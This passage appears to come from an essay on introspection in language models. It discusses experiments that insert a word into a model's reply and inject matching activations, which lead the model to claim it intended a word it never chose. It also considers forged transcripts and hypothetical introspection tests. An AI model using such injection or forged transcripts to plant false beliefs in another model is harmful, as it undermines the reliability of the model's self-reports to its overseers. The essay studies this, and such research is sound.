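Better introspection could help most when a model is asked about a recorded episode. In the dispute over the sales figure, for example, the model might be right more often about a compromise it considered but never wrote down. The tester could check such claims by rerunning the saved conversation.

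One of Lindsey's experiments, which resembles the Swedish choice-blindness study, suggests that models already have a little of this ability. Lindsey put an unsuitable word, such as "bread," into the model's reply as though the model had written it, and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 typically treated the word as an accident, whereas most of the Swedish participants had accepted the wrong face. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So it was apparently using its earlier internal state as well as the text.

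In ordinary use, a fresh copy given the same text could do the same, so this isn't a private memory of the conversation. It may still make the model better than a different one at judging which replies it would have meant. It might even help a model recognize a forged transcript, though nobody seems to have tested that with a whole disagreement. These judgments can also be wrong, since injecting "bread" made the model report that it had intended a word it never chose.

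Suppose a future model passes all of these tests. It describes its arithmetic correctly, mentions every hint it uses, predicts when it will give way and names every injected thought. If a tester asks it to recall a quarrel with a childhood friend, it still can't, because it never had a childhood friend. Its introspection could at most let it notice that it was making up a story and say so, in which case the SWIS would produce no score.
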